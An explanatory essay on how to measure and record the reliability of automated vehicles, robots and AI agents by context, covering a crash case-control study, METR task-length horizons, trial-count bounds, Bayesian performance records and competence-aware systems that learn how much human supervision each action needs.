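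Abdel-Aty and Ding used a matched case-control study. The cases were 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California. For each one, they chose five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same location, or a similar one nearby, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features distinguished the automated vehicles' crashes from the human drivers'.

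In a medical study the controls are usually people without the disease. Here the controls had also crashed, so the odds ratio doesn't compare the chance of crashing. It compares the mix of crashes that each group has. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles at dusk and 5 at other times, while an automated fleet has 2.1 at dusk and 0.4 at other times. If both do the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio is:

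(2.1 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (5 ÷ 5) = 5.25

The automated fleet in this example is less than half as likely as a human to crash at dusk. Dusk is a weakness only compared with the fleet's own performance at other times. A planner who read 5.25 as the ratio of the machine's risk to the human's, as Abdel-Aty and Ding describe it in places, would wrongly choose the human driver at dusk.

The figure also depends on very few crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding report in their supplement that 2.55% of the 548 crashes happened at dawn or dusk, which is 14 crashes. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from 2.55 to 10.79.

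The raw data are more worrying because they show the opposite pattern. Dawn and dusk account for 4.89% of the human drivers' crashes, nearly twice the share for automated vehicles, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.5 before any matching or adjustment. The model's estimate is 5.25, about ten times as high. There can be good reasons for such a large change, because the two groups drive in different places and at different hours. But the crashes were also matched on time of day, and two crashes at 6 p.m. on the same street will usually have similar light unless they happened in different seasons. A group of matched crashes that all have the same light adds nothing to the estimate for light, so the 5.25 may come from an even smaller and rather odd subset of the data.

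The figure for turning is less fragile because about 59 of the 548 crashes involved a turn. Its raw odds ratio is close to 1, so it also depends on the model, but less. Cicchino found no benefit from pedestrian braking when cars were turning, which is a separate reason to suspect that turns are hard for machines. Her most striking result was for unlit roads at night, but the matched sample has only about two crashes in that condition, too few to be useful.

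The 5.25 comes only from Level 4 vehicles, so the criticism that the study mixes different kinds of systems applies only to the full set of 2,100 crashes, nearly half of which involved Level 2 driver assistance. A more relevant worry is that a person may be driving a Level 4 vehicle when it crashes. Among the rear-end crashes in which a Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one, 72% happened in conventional mode, with a person driving both vehicles. If the matched sample includes crashes like these, part of the result reflects test drivers' performance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas, an engineer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, also objected that the study doesn't describe the systems in detail. Fourteen crashes spread over several companies and years of software can't be used to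 measure the reliability of any one system.

### Crashes per mile

One could divide crashes by miles driven in each condition, but Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison of automated and human-driven vehicles isn't yet viable because their exposure is so unequal. The figures in their supplement show how misleading such a comparison can be. Automated test vehicles in California had 150 crashes in about 6 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles. Human drivers had about 187,000 crashes in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million miles (the supplement prints this rate ten times too low). Taken at face value, these rates mean the automated vehicles crashed 47 times as often per mile.

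But the human figure includes only fatal and injury crashes, while about two thirds of the automated vehicles' crashes in the matched sample injured nobody. Even with a correction for this difference, the totals can't be used to test the claim about dusk because neither is broken down by lighting conditions.

A company that runs driverless cars could measure reliability in each lighting condition much better, because it knows where each car was at every moment and can work out how high the sun was. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with human benchmarks for the same cities and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. That result is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in turning, although many intersection crashes involve cars going straight and the researchers work for Waymo. Their analysis sorts crashes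 by type and not by lighting, so it doesn't test the figure for dusk. Publishing miles and crashes separately for daylight, dusk, lit streets and unlit roads would test that figure better than another model of the crashes alone.

### Longer tasks

Reliability can vary as much with the task as with the surroundings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliability changes with task length for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work such as writing and testing software. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled human, gives the tasks to agents, and fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both are measured in human working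 time, which may be very different from the time the agent takes.

The two horizons are far apart. METR's estimates for two models in late 2025 were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5 has a much longer horizon than the other model at 50% but a slightly shorter one at 80%, so neither horizon alone is enough to rank them. Someone who can check the output and discard failures might prefer Opus 4.5 for long tasks, but someone who needs to rely on the result would have little reason to.

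Many uses need far more than 80%. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so if *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at a task of length *t* is:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve, which the two horizons fix at about 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. Setting success to 99% gives horizons of about 45 seconds and 7 seconds, respectively. These numbers are too uncertain to take literally, because they extend the curve far beyond the points used to calculate them. They show that a model can have a 50% horizon of several hours and still do very little work that a user could safely leave unchecked, and that measuring 99% reliability would require a great many short tasks with almost no scoring errors.

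Newer models have much longer 50% horizons. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Mythos value is therefore better read as a lower bound, and the Opus 4.6 value is roughly the newest one usable as a point estimate.

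Even values below 16 hours are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the same model's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Length is also only one property of a task. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear scoring, and an agent that can do a four-hour programming task might fail at a ten-minute task that depends on knowing a particular company's habits.

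### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is accurate when there are more than about 30 runs, and the exact formula gives the values for shorter records.

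| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a machine completes 3,000 runs by day and 30 at night without a failure, its maker can claim a failure rate below 0.1% by day. At night, the maker can claim only that the rate is probably below 10%, a limit a hundred times higher. The machine could be equally reliable in both conditions, but 30 runs are too few to show it.

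The first two rows roughly match the number of runs in IIHS's tests. The 2022 night ratings used five runs per speed and scenario, and the current test uses three, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*. Three to five runs are enough to find a car that usually fails, which is what a consumer rating needs to do, but five clean runs can't distinguish a car that fails once in ten runs from one that fails once in a thousand. Repeated runs with the same dummy on the same track are also nearly identical, so we learn less from them about varied real roads than the formula suggests.

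A record with one failure can still support the claim, but it takes more runs. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a maker that wanted to claim 0.1% would need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. For the detector that found 70 of 100 people at night, the plausible range for the detection rate is roughly 60% to 78%. By day, when it found 891 of 900, the range is about 98.1% to 99.5%.

The same arithmetic makes deaths a poor measure of a new system's safety. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a human benchmark of one death per 108 million miles in California. An automated fleet would have to drive about 324 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. If a tenth of its miles were at night, meeting the same benchmark for night driving alone would take 3.24 billion miles in total. A few crashes can reveal a weakness much sooner, as Tesla's crashes in low visibility did,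 but they don't show how often such crashes happen.

Dividing the record into more conditions multiplies the number of test runs needed. Three classes of lighting, four of weather, five of road and six of task make 360 combinations. At 3,000 failure-free runs for each, a maker would need 1.08 million runs. If each run took five minutes, they would take more than ten years on a single track operating day and night. Adding the four outfits from IIHS's clothing study would raise the total to 4.32 million runs. A major software update could make much of the evidence obsolete before the testing was half finished. Requiring only 30 failure-free runs for each of the 360 combinations would cut the total to 10,800, but the maker could then rule out only failure rates above 10% in each combination.

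When many cells are tested, some will also pass by chance. If the true failure rate were 0.12% everywhere, each cell would have a 2.7% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 runs. About 10 of the 360 cells would therefore seem to support the 0.1% claim even though none met it.

A narrow operational design domain needs much less testing. A maker that allows only daylight, dry weather or light rain, motorways, and two tasks has four cells to fill, which takes 12,000 runs. The maker therefore has good reason to start with limits like Drive Pilot's, even if it suspects that the machine could do more. It can add night driving when it has the evidence, which means filling another four cells.

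A maker also doesn't need 3,000 runs in every cell. It can do most of its testing where people drive often or where a failure would kill someone, and forbid the system from driving in snow on mountain roads. It can also pool evidence from similar cells, but the Honda's results at 10 and 20 lux show that a car can perform quite differently in two cells that an engineer would consider similar.

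## How is the record updated as experience accumulates?

A machine in service produces new results every day, so whoever keeps a separate record for each condition needs a rule for adding them. The usual rule is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the machine's possible success rates, set before any testing, and updates that distribution with each result.

### Counting with a Beta distribution

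Engineers often choose a Beta distribution for the success rate in each context, because updating it takes only addition. It has two parameters. If both start at 1, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the "uniform" prior. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the mean is:

mean = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)

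The prior therefore has the same effect as two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. Suppose a machine has 98 successes and 2 failures by day, and 4 successes and 1 failure at night:

| Context | Successes | Failures | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98 | 2 | 0.971 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Night | 4 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| Pooled | 102 | 3 | 0.963 | 0.92 to 0.99 |

The pooled mean is close to the day mean because nearly all the trials took place by day. Its range doesn't include the night mean, so someone who saw only the pooled row would see no sign of a problem.

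But the night row is only weak evidence that the machine is worse at night than by day. The same arithmetic gives a 98% chance that it is worse, but that chance was already 97% before the first night trial, because a uniform prior treats every success rate as equally likely and nearly all of them are below 0.97. A machine whose true success rate at night was 97% would still fail at least once in five runs about 14% of the time. With so few trials, the result depends mostly on the prior, and a uniform prior is pessimistic for a machine that engineers have good reason to think competent.

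### The same counts as an opinion

Subjective logic, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, represents the same evidence as an opinion, a triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sums to one:

- belief = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)
- disbelief = *f* ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)

The day record becomes about (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and the night record about (0.57, 0.14, 0.29). Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives back the Beta mean, so an opinion adds no information to the two counts. It is useful because it shows lack of evidence as a separate number. A machine that nobody has tested and a machine that has failed 500 times in 1,000 both have a mean of 0.5, but the opinion for the untested machine is (0, 0, 1), while the opinion for the other has almost no uncertainty.

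Cerutti and colleagues combine the record with a second opinion about how far the record applies in the present context. They require that full confidence in the context leave the record unchanged, that full disbelief produce full disbelief, that complete uncertainty produce complete uncertainty, and that belief never rise above what the record supports. None of the eleven existing subjective logic operators they checked met all four requirements, so they defined a new one.

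The usual discounting operator turns disbelief about the context into uncertainty about the reading. An analyst whose sensor has just been through a sandstorm would end up with no view on the reading, even though she has good reason to think it is wrong.

### Borrowing from similar contexts

Five night trials are very few, and it seems wasteful to ignore a hundred day trials of the same machine. One option is to count each day trial as a fraction of a night trial, according to how similar the two contexts are:

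| Weight of each day trial | Estimate for night | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.02 |

The uncertainty falls whether or not the borrowing was justified. If the true night success rate is 70%, a weight of 0.1 makes the estimate less accurate while making it look better supported. Night trials eventually correct this error if the weight is small. After 100 night trials with 70 successes, the estimate is 0.72 with a weight of 0.1, but still 0.84 with a weight of 1.

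A hierarchical model estimates the weight from the data. It treats the success rates in different contexts as draws from one common distribution and estimates how spread out that distribution is. If a machine's rates in many other contexts all lie close to 95%, the common distribution might count as much as 20 trials, which would raise the night estimate to 0.92. If the rates vary widely, it might count as much as only two, and the estimate would be 0.84. The model needs a fair number of contexts to do this, because it can't estimate how much contexts tend to differ from day and night alone.

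Borrowing from other contexts also assumes that the new context comes from the same population as they do, and it is most likely to mislead when that assumption is wrong. In Cicchino's crash data, automatic braking for pedestrians helped about as much under street lights as in daylight. A model with only those two results would predict a similar benefit on unlit roads, where she found none. Similarity between contexts helps only if it is based on the conditions that make the machine fail, and engineers often don't know those conditions until they have tested the new context.

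Lin and Dong (2017), in *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things*, mainly use a device's record on past tasks to estimate how far to trust it with a new one. They study networks of connected devices that request services from each other, and they define a context as a task type plus an environment. In their example, Alice wants live traffic data from Bob's phone, which has never supplied any but has supplied the location data and images that the traffic task needs. Lin and Dong therefore split every task into characteristics. For each characteristic of the new task, they average the device's scores on past tasks that shared it, giving more weight to tasks in which it mattered more. The device's score for the new task is a weighted sum of these averages.

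Suppose Bob's phone scores 0.95 on location tasks and 0.70 on image tasks, and both matter equally. The method's weighted sum gives 0.825. That seems too high, because the traffic task needs both parts to work, and if they fail independently, both work only 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of the time. A phone with perfect location data and a broken camera would score 0.5 even though it could never do the task. A weighted sum suits tasks where strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, which isn't true of many safety tasks.

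Lin and Dong instead try to remove the environment's effect. They score each environment from near 0 (hostile) to 1 (amicable). In a simple illustration, they divide the observed success rate by the lowest environment score among the devices involved. A 70% success rate in an environment scored 0.7 becomes 100%, so success in worse conditions counts for more.

This is unfair because bad conditions don't reduce every device's success by the same proportion. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did about as well on IIHS's dark track as in the light, so dividing its night result by a score for darkness would correct for a handicap it didn't have. The division also turns the record back into one number. To estimate how a device does at night, a reader has to multiply that number by the darkness score, which gives a wrong answer for any device that darkness affects unusually.

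### Records by place

For a robot that repeats the same route, the context can simply be a location. The robot may fail at one corner every time for reasons nobody thought to list as a condition, and a record kept by location will still capture those failures.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Gurău, Tong and Posner, 2016) introduced "performance records", which keep a separate Beta distribution for each location along a route, starting from a uniform prior. A longer version, *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017), applies them to two pedestrian detectors, counting a correct detection as a success and a missed person or a false alarm as a failure. The data came from eight trips along the same route in Milton Keynes over six months, about 60 km and 70,000 images in total.

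To count failures, the researchers needed to know where the pedestrians really were. Labelling 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so they used a laser-based detector on the same vehicle as the reference. They checked this reference on a dataset with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, and the camera's scores against the laser correlated strongly with its scores against the labels, though the laser missed some people the camera had found.

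Gurău and colleagues compared two ways of using the history. The location record uses every past observation near the vehicle's current position. The appearance record uses only past images that the navigation system can match to the live one, so on a dark evening it relies mostly on earlier drives that looked similar. For each image, the system used one of these records to decide whether the car should drive itself or a human should take over. The table shows results at one setting of the decision threshold. The last column is the share of all images in which the car wrongly drove itself, divided by the share in which it drove itself.

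| Detector and record | Images where the car drove itself | Of those, images with a detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector, location | 7% | 21% |
| Older detector, appearance | 41% | 30% |
| Neural network, location | 17% | 41% |
| Neural network, appearance | 33% | 43% |

If the car had always driven itself, it would have encountered errors in 43% of images with the older detector and 51% with the neural network. Both records therefore helped the older detector substantially by identifying the easier parts of the route, but they helped the neural network much less. Gurău and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two records matters less for the neural network because it may already cope with changes in appearance.

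They conclude that both records beat always driving and always handing over, but this isn't true at every setting. At the setting in the table, the location record led to the wrong decision for 53% of images with the older detector, mostly by handing over when the detector was working perfectly. Always driving would have been wrong for 43%, and the appearance record was wrong for 40%.

The decisions were also very unstable. In one configuration of the neural network, the system's decision changed after only a metre on average. No human could take over that often, and Gurău and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to resume control. The location record can forecast trouble before the trip begins, which the appearance record can't do because it depends on the live image.

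Some failures had fixed causes. One bike rack always set off false detections, and images were often overexposed where the vehicle came out of a tunnel. Fixed causes make a record by place useful, but they also break the counting method's assumption that observations at a location are independent. The vehicle took an image roughly every 0.9 metres, so a rack that stayed in view for 20 metres could add over 20 failures on a single trip. The Beta distribution would then be much too narrow, because it would treat repeated images of one rack on one day as independent evidence.

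Churchill, Tong and colleagues (2015), in *Know Your Limits*, recorded a different kind of performance, which is whether a robot can work out where it is. Their robot learns a route when someone drives it along the route once, and then finds its position by matching its camera images to stored ones. It can lose its position if it strays too far to one side, for example to get round an obstacle. The researchers taught it a 110-metre route in central Oxford. On a second pass, the robot left the path every metre or two along the straight sections and continued sideways until it was lost.

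From these results they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts performance at a new point from nearby observations and is less certain further from them. It borrows from past results using similarity weights, but the data determine how quickly those weights fall with distance. The robot could stray several metres in an open area, but less than a metre of deviation beside a wall was enough to lose it.

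On six further runs with 6,329 images, the robot determined its position in 95.5% of the cases where the model predicted that it would. The model also correctly predicted 99.3% of the successes. Precision was worst, at 85.6%, on a run where the researchers deliberately cut corners while driving the robot, because it faced a different direction from the one it had learned. The model assumed that the robot always drove parallel to the path, so the record did not include heading. The results are good, but they cover one short route.

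A record of places is of little use on a street the robot has never visited. *Off the Beaten Track*, by Dequaire, Tong and colleagues, uses experience from places the robot knows to predict how far it can stray in distant places that look similar, without repeat runs there. *Compensating for Context by Learning Local Models of Perception Performance* (2018) compares three ways to learn local models of this sort and uses them to predict failures in a ground robot's motion estimates.

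Other methods leave out the history of the place. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) plan routes around likely perception errors without collecting failure statistics for each location. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict from a drone's current images whether its vision was about to fail. When the predicted risk went above 0.5 during a forest flight, the drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds to get better images. These methods still learn from past failures, but they pool the failures from all locations.

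Recent work suggests that a record by place predicts how much of a route will cause trouble better than it predicts which parts will. Hussaini, Fischer and Milford (2026), in *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition*, studied systems that recognise a place by matching a new image to stored ones. Storing more images improves the matching but uses more memory. They split each route into segments and used two trips to choose how many images to store, so that a required share of segments would reach a required accuracy on a third, unseen trip. In Oxford, for example, the first two trips were in sun and rain and the third was at dusk.

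With one density for the whole route, the method succeeded in 98 of 100 combinations of target, dataset and recognition system, while storing 23% of the images on average. Those 98 include eight combinations where even the fullest map missed the target, so the system met the target in 90. When Hussaini and colleagues chose a separate density for each segment, the success rate fell to 79%, or 92% with equal storage. Errors about individual segments partly cancel out in a decision about the whole route. A plain table of past performance by segment worked as well as their trained predictor, which suggests that a simple record may be enough.

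One map in their results is an extreme example of how an average can mislead. Its mean accuracy was 91.94%, but only 1% of segments reached 100%. Reaching 100% is demanding because each segment has about 200 images. A system that was right 99% of the time, independently for each image, would get every image right in only 13% of segments. Still, the mean alone doesn't show how the errors are spread along the route.

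### Old evidence

Beta counting ignores the order of the results, so a failure from three years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Old results can mislead if someone has since removed the bike rack or the camera has deteriorated. The standard remedy is a forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies both counts before each new result is added.

Discounting old results limits how strong the record can become. If each new run multiplies the weight of earlier results by 0.99, the total weight can't exceed 100 runs. Ruling out a failure rate above *p* takes about 3/*p* clean runs, so the maker could never claim a failure rate below about 3%, even after a million clean runs. To claim 0.1%, the maker would need a factor of about 0.9997, and an old result would then take some 2,000 runs to lose half its weight. If the machine got worse, the record would be slow to reflect the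 change.

Lin and Dong apply forgetting to the success rate itself. Their new estimate is *β* times the old one plus (1 − *β*) times the latest result. With *β* at 0.9, one failure lowers an estimate from 0.97 to 0.87. This method reacts quickly, but it doesn't track the number of results, so an estimate from five results looks the same as one from 500. Shrinking the counts is better because the uncertainty then grows as the evidence ages. If the night counts lose half their weight, the opinion changes from (0.57, 0.14, 0.29) to about (0.44, 0.11, 0.44).

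Someone also has to decide what makes old evidence lose weight. If it loses weight over time, the machine's record in snow weakens every summer, even though snow hasn't changed since last winter. If it loses weight only when new results arrive in the same context, a three-year-old record of night driving keeps its full weight for as long as the machine doesn't drive at night. The appearance record of Gurău and colleagues partly avoids this choice because it selects past drives by how closely they look like the present one, rather than by date. But even when the images match perfectly, the software that interprets them may have changed since the earlier drive.

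### Software updates

An update to a machine can immediately make its record obsolete. The update can also improve the machine on average while making it worse in one condition, such as at night, so a higher overall score doesn't show that the machine's night record still holds.

None of these studies followed one system through an update, but the comparison of two detectors in Milton Keynes is the closest case. On the same images, the older detector made no errors in 57% and the neural network made none in 49%. The neural network did better on standard benchmarks, and Gurău and colleagues suspect that it lost points here for detecting people the laser had missed. A record can therefore depend on the scoring method as well as the machine, and an engineer who changes either should be wary of combining new results with old ones.

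Starting again from zero after each update is the safest remedy, but it requires the most testing. A maker with 3,000 clean runs in each context would have to repeat them all. It could instead keep the old counts at a reduced weight, as it would when borrowing from a similar context. If old trials keep a fifth of their weight, the day estimate drops from 0.971 to 0.936, which is still informative. The night opinion becomes (0.27, 0.07, 0.67), which is mostly ignorance. One fifth is a guess about how much the update changed, and a bad guess could hide a new fault.

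When perception software changes, the maker can run the new version on recorded sensor data, as Gurău and colleagues did when they scored two detectors on the same drives. This can rebuild a large record in days without anyone driving, although the maker has to store the raw data and have a reliable reference for the right answers. The method works much less well for decisions, because a new version that brakes earlier would have ended up in a different position and seen different images. Also, if engineers used the old recordings to tune the new version, its results on them will be misleadingly good.

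### Missing evidence

Suppose an operator lets the machine drive only in contexts where its estimated success rate is at least 0.9. After 4 successes and 1 failure at night, the estimate is 0.714, so the machine no longer drives at night and the estimate never changes. This is right if the machine is bad in the dark. But about one in seven machines with a true night success rate of 97% would fail at least once in their first five night runs, and the rule would ban all of them from night driving indefinitely. The rule does correct the opposite error, because a bad machine that gets lucky by day would keep driving, and its later failures would lower its estimate.

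The choice of prior can make this worse. Churchill and colleagues assume that the robot can't find its position anywhere it hasn't been, which is sensible for a planner meant to keep the robot from getting lost. But a robot that acted on this assumption would never leave the path, so it would never learn that it can safely stray several metres in the open area.

Borrowing can cause the opposite error. If each day trial counts as a tenth of a night trial, then 1,000 day trials with 980 successes raise the night estimate to 0.963, and the machine would get permission to drive at night without any new night trials. Capping the total weight of borrowed evidence at, say, ten trials prevents this, but then only real night trials can lift the ban on night driving.

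There are a few ways to get those trials. Churchill and colleagues sent their robot off the path until it got lost, which was acceptable because it could estimate its own motion well enough to find its way back. This required an extra pass over the route and many deliberate failures, so a car among pedestrians can't collect evidence the same way. It can instead run its detector in the background while a human drives, and compare the results with laser data afterwards. This provides evidence from night driving at little risk, but requires a driver and the extra sensor. The comparison shows whether the car detected a pedestrian, but supervised trials are needed to show whether it would have stopped in time.

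Nights when a human chooses to drive may also be unrepresentative. If drivers stay at home in fog, or operators send the test cars only to well-lit streets, the night record will consist mostly of easy nights. It could contain thousands of clean runs and still include almost no data from the unlit roads where pedestrian braking showed no benefit.

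## How can a machine learn where it needs help?

An operator who lets a machine work only where its record is good may never find out that it could work elsewhere. Partial supervision avoids this problem because the machine can add to its record at little risk, either by asking for approval before it acts or by acting while someone watches. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns from people's responses how much human involvement each action needs.

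### Choosing an action and a level together

The system has four levels of autonomy, which don't correspond to SAE's six driving levels:

| Level | What the human does | Feedback the machine gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| 1, verified | Answers a request before the machine acts | Approval or refusal |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or silence |
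| 3, unsupervised | Nothing | None |

A planner uses three models to choose among them. The domain model describes the surroundings as a set of states. It gives the cost of each action in each state and the probability that the action leads to each other state. With this model alone, the planner would look for the route that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

The autonomy model adds an autonomy profile, which lists the permitted levels for each action in each state. A profile might allow levels 0 and 1 for opening a door but all four levels for driving along an empty path. The planner can't choose a level outside the profile.

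The human feedback model includes the feedback profile, which is the estimated probability of each human response to each action at each level. The machine starts without these probabilities and learns them from approvals, refusals and overrides. The model also includes the burden that each kind of help places on the person who gives it.

The planner then chooses an action and a level together. The level affects what will probably happen next. After a refusal, the robot stays where it is and has wasted a request, while after an override, the human decides where it goes. The planner may therefore avoid an action altogether if people often refuse it. In one simulation, a delivery robot could learn to go round a car park instead of using crosswalks with poor visibility.

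### Crossing a road at night

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road at night, and its profile allows only manual control or a request for approval. It costs 10 units for a person to steer the robot across, 4 to answer a request and 2 to supervise a crossing. After a refusal or an override, the person has to steer, which adds 10. If *p* is the chance of approval and *q* the chance of an override, the expected costs are:

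- **Manual control:** 10
- **Asking first:** 4 + 10(1 − *p*)
- **Supervised crossing:** 2 + 10*q*

After 20 requests at night and 18 approvals, the robot estimates *p* at about 0.9, so asking costs 5. It has never crossed under supervision at night, so it has no evidence about *q*. If its default guess is 0.5, it estimates that a supervised crossing costs 7. A planner that always chose the option with the lowest estimated cost would keep asking for approval every night, even if nobody would need to override the robot during a supervised crossing.

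The robot therefore has to try levels that don't look best. Basich and colleagues let it explore only the levels next to its current one, and it tries the ones with lower expected costs more often. With the costs above, it would be about 20 times as likely to try a supervised crossing as manual control.

Random exploration is dangerous near traffic, so a restriction called gated exploration requires a human to agree to add a forbidden level to the robot's profile before the robot can try it. Suppose the supervisor agrees and then overrides one of the first ten supervised crossings. The estimated cost falls from 7 to 3, and supervised crossing becomes the robot's usual choice at night. If she had overridden five of the ten, the estimate would have stayed at 7 and the robot would have gone back to asking. Its daytime estimates are separate, so it might already cross alone by day.

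The human's permission matters most at the last step, when the robot starts crossing unsupervised. This level needs no human help, so the robot will favor it unless the domain model includes a realistic chance of an accident. The robot also gets no feedback once it is unsupervised, so if its lens gets dirty a month later, the feedback profile won't change.

Basich and colleagues suggest making the starting profile strict where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser elsewhere. One of their examples is a car that may at first drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather, much like what Drive Pilot's permit allows. Unlike Drive Pilot, their car would have a procedure for gaining permission to drive itself in more conditions.

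### Competence depends on the human

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human will respond. They prove that the system will eventually operate at its competence, whatever its initial guesses about the human, if several assumptions hold:

- The human nearly always gives the same response to the same situation.
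- The probabilities of the human's responses don't change over time.
- The machine keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- The human is willing to permit every level on some path from the starting level to the best one.

The last assumption could fail for mundane reasons. A company might be willing to let a robot cross roads alone after a year of supervised crossings, but have nobody free to supervise those crossings. The proof also covers only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't give the number of crossings needed.

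Basich and colleagues say that competence in this sense measures the human and the machine together, so it is not the same as the robot's reliability. A robot that crosses safely 999 times in 1,000 has the lowest competence if its supervisor never approves a crossing, while one that crosses safely 80% of the time could end up unsupervised if its supervisor is careless. The theorem shows that the robot will learn what its supervisor allows, but whether that is safe depends on her judgement.

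The second assumption is also unrealistic at first, since people change their minds about a robot as they watch it. Basich and colleagues argue that the feedback will stabilize as long as the robot's abilities stay fixed. A software update would make the feedback change again, just as an update makes a record of successes and failures partly obsolete.

### The delivery and driving simulations

Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with a simulated human. In the first domain, a robot delivered packages on a campus with crosswalks and doors. It could see the colour of each door, but the meaning of the colours differed between buildings, so it had to learn from feedback which doors it was allowed to open. At every obstacle, it began with only manual control and requests for approval. This is how its actions were divided between the levels when it repeated one delivery:

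| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot needed supervision only temporarily. By episode 150, it either acted alone or handed over completely, because the two middle levels weren't worth using for this task.

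The main measure was level-optimality, the share of states in which the system chose the best level. On the repeated delivery, it reached almost 100% after about 275 feedback signals in the states that the robot could still encounter. Across all states it stayed at about 90%, because the robot had stopped visiting most of them. With random deliveries, level-optimality across all states reached about 95% by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals.

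In the second domain, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before pulling out. Once in that lane, it could no longer wait safely for an answer, so the profile allowed only manual control or supervision. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 feedback signals and learned to do the whole manoeuvre unsupervised.

Sixty signals is very few for a maneuver as dangerous as driving into oncoming traffic. Even 60 runs without a failure in a single context would only rule out failure rates above about 5%, and these signals were spread over many states. The car learned so quickly because the simulated human gave consistent answers that reflected what the car could do. A real supervisor who is consistently wrong about the car will teach it the wrong thing just as quickly. The remaining 10% of states are also a concern because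 the car visited them rarely or never, and rare situations are often the ones where it needs help.

### If "dark" is missing from the model

The robot in the road-crossing example could keep separate estimates for day and night only because its model included darkness. Suppose the model leaves out darkness, and the supervisor approves 49 of 50 crossings by day and 1 of 50 at night. She is very consistent, but the robot records 50 approvals and 50 refusals for what looks like the same situation. It would probably keep asking for approval indefinitely or stop trying to cross, although it could cross safely by day.

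Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, treat this apparent randomness as a clue. If people are nearly always consistent, feedback that looks random suggests that the human is using information the robot's model leaves out. Their method searches for it as follows:

1. Find a state and action that the robot has encountered at least 30 times but for which it still can't predict the human's response confidently.
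2. Measure how strongly each unused feature correlates with the responses in that state.
3. Add the most promising feature and retrain the feedback profile on 75% of the data.
4. Test the new profile on the other 25%.
5. Keep the feature if predictions improve by a set amount and no other state becomes harder to predict.

In the example, the correlation between darkness and refusal is 0.96. Once the robot adds darkness to its model, it can predict 98 of the 100 responses.

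The experiment used a similar campus, but the robot's model initially included only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered visibility at crosswalks and the size and opening mechanism of doors. Basich and colleagues made 5% of the feedback random and added misleading features, such as door colour, which always matched door size in one building.

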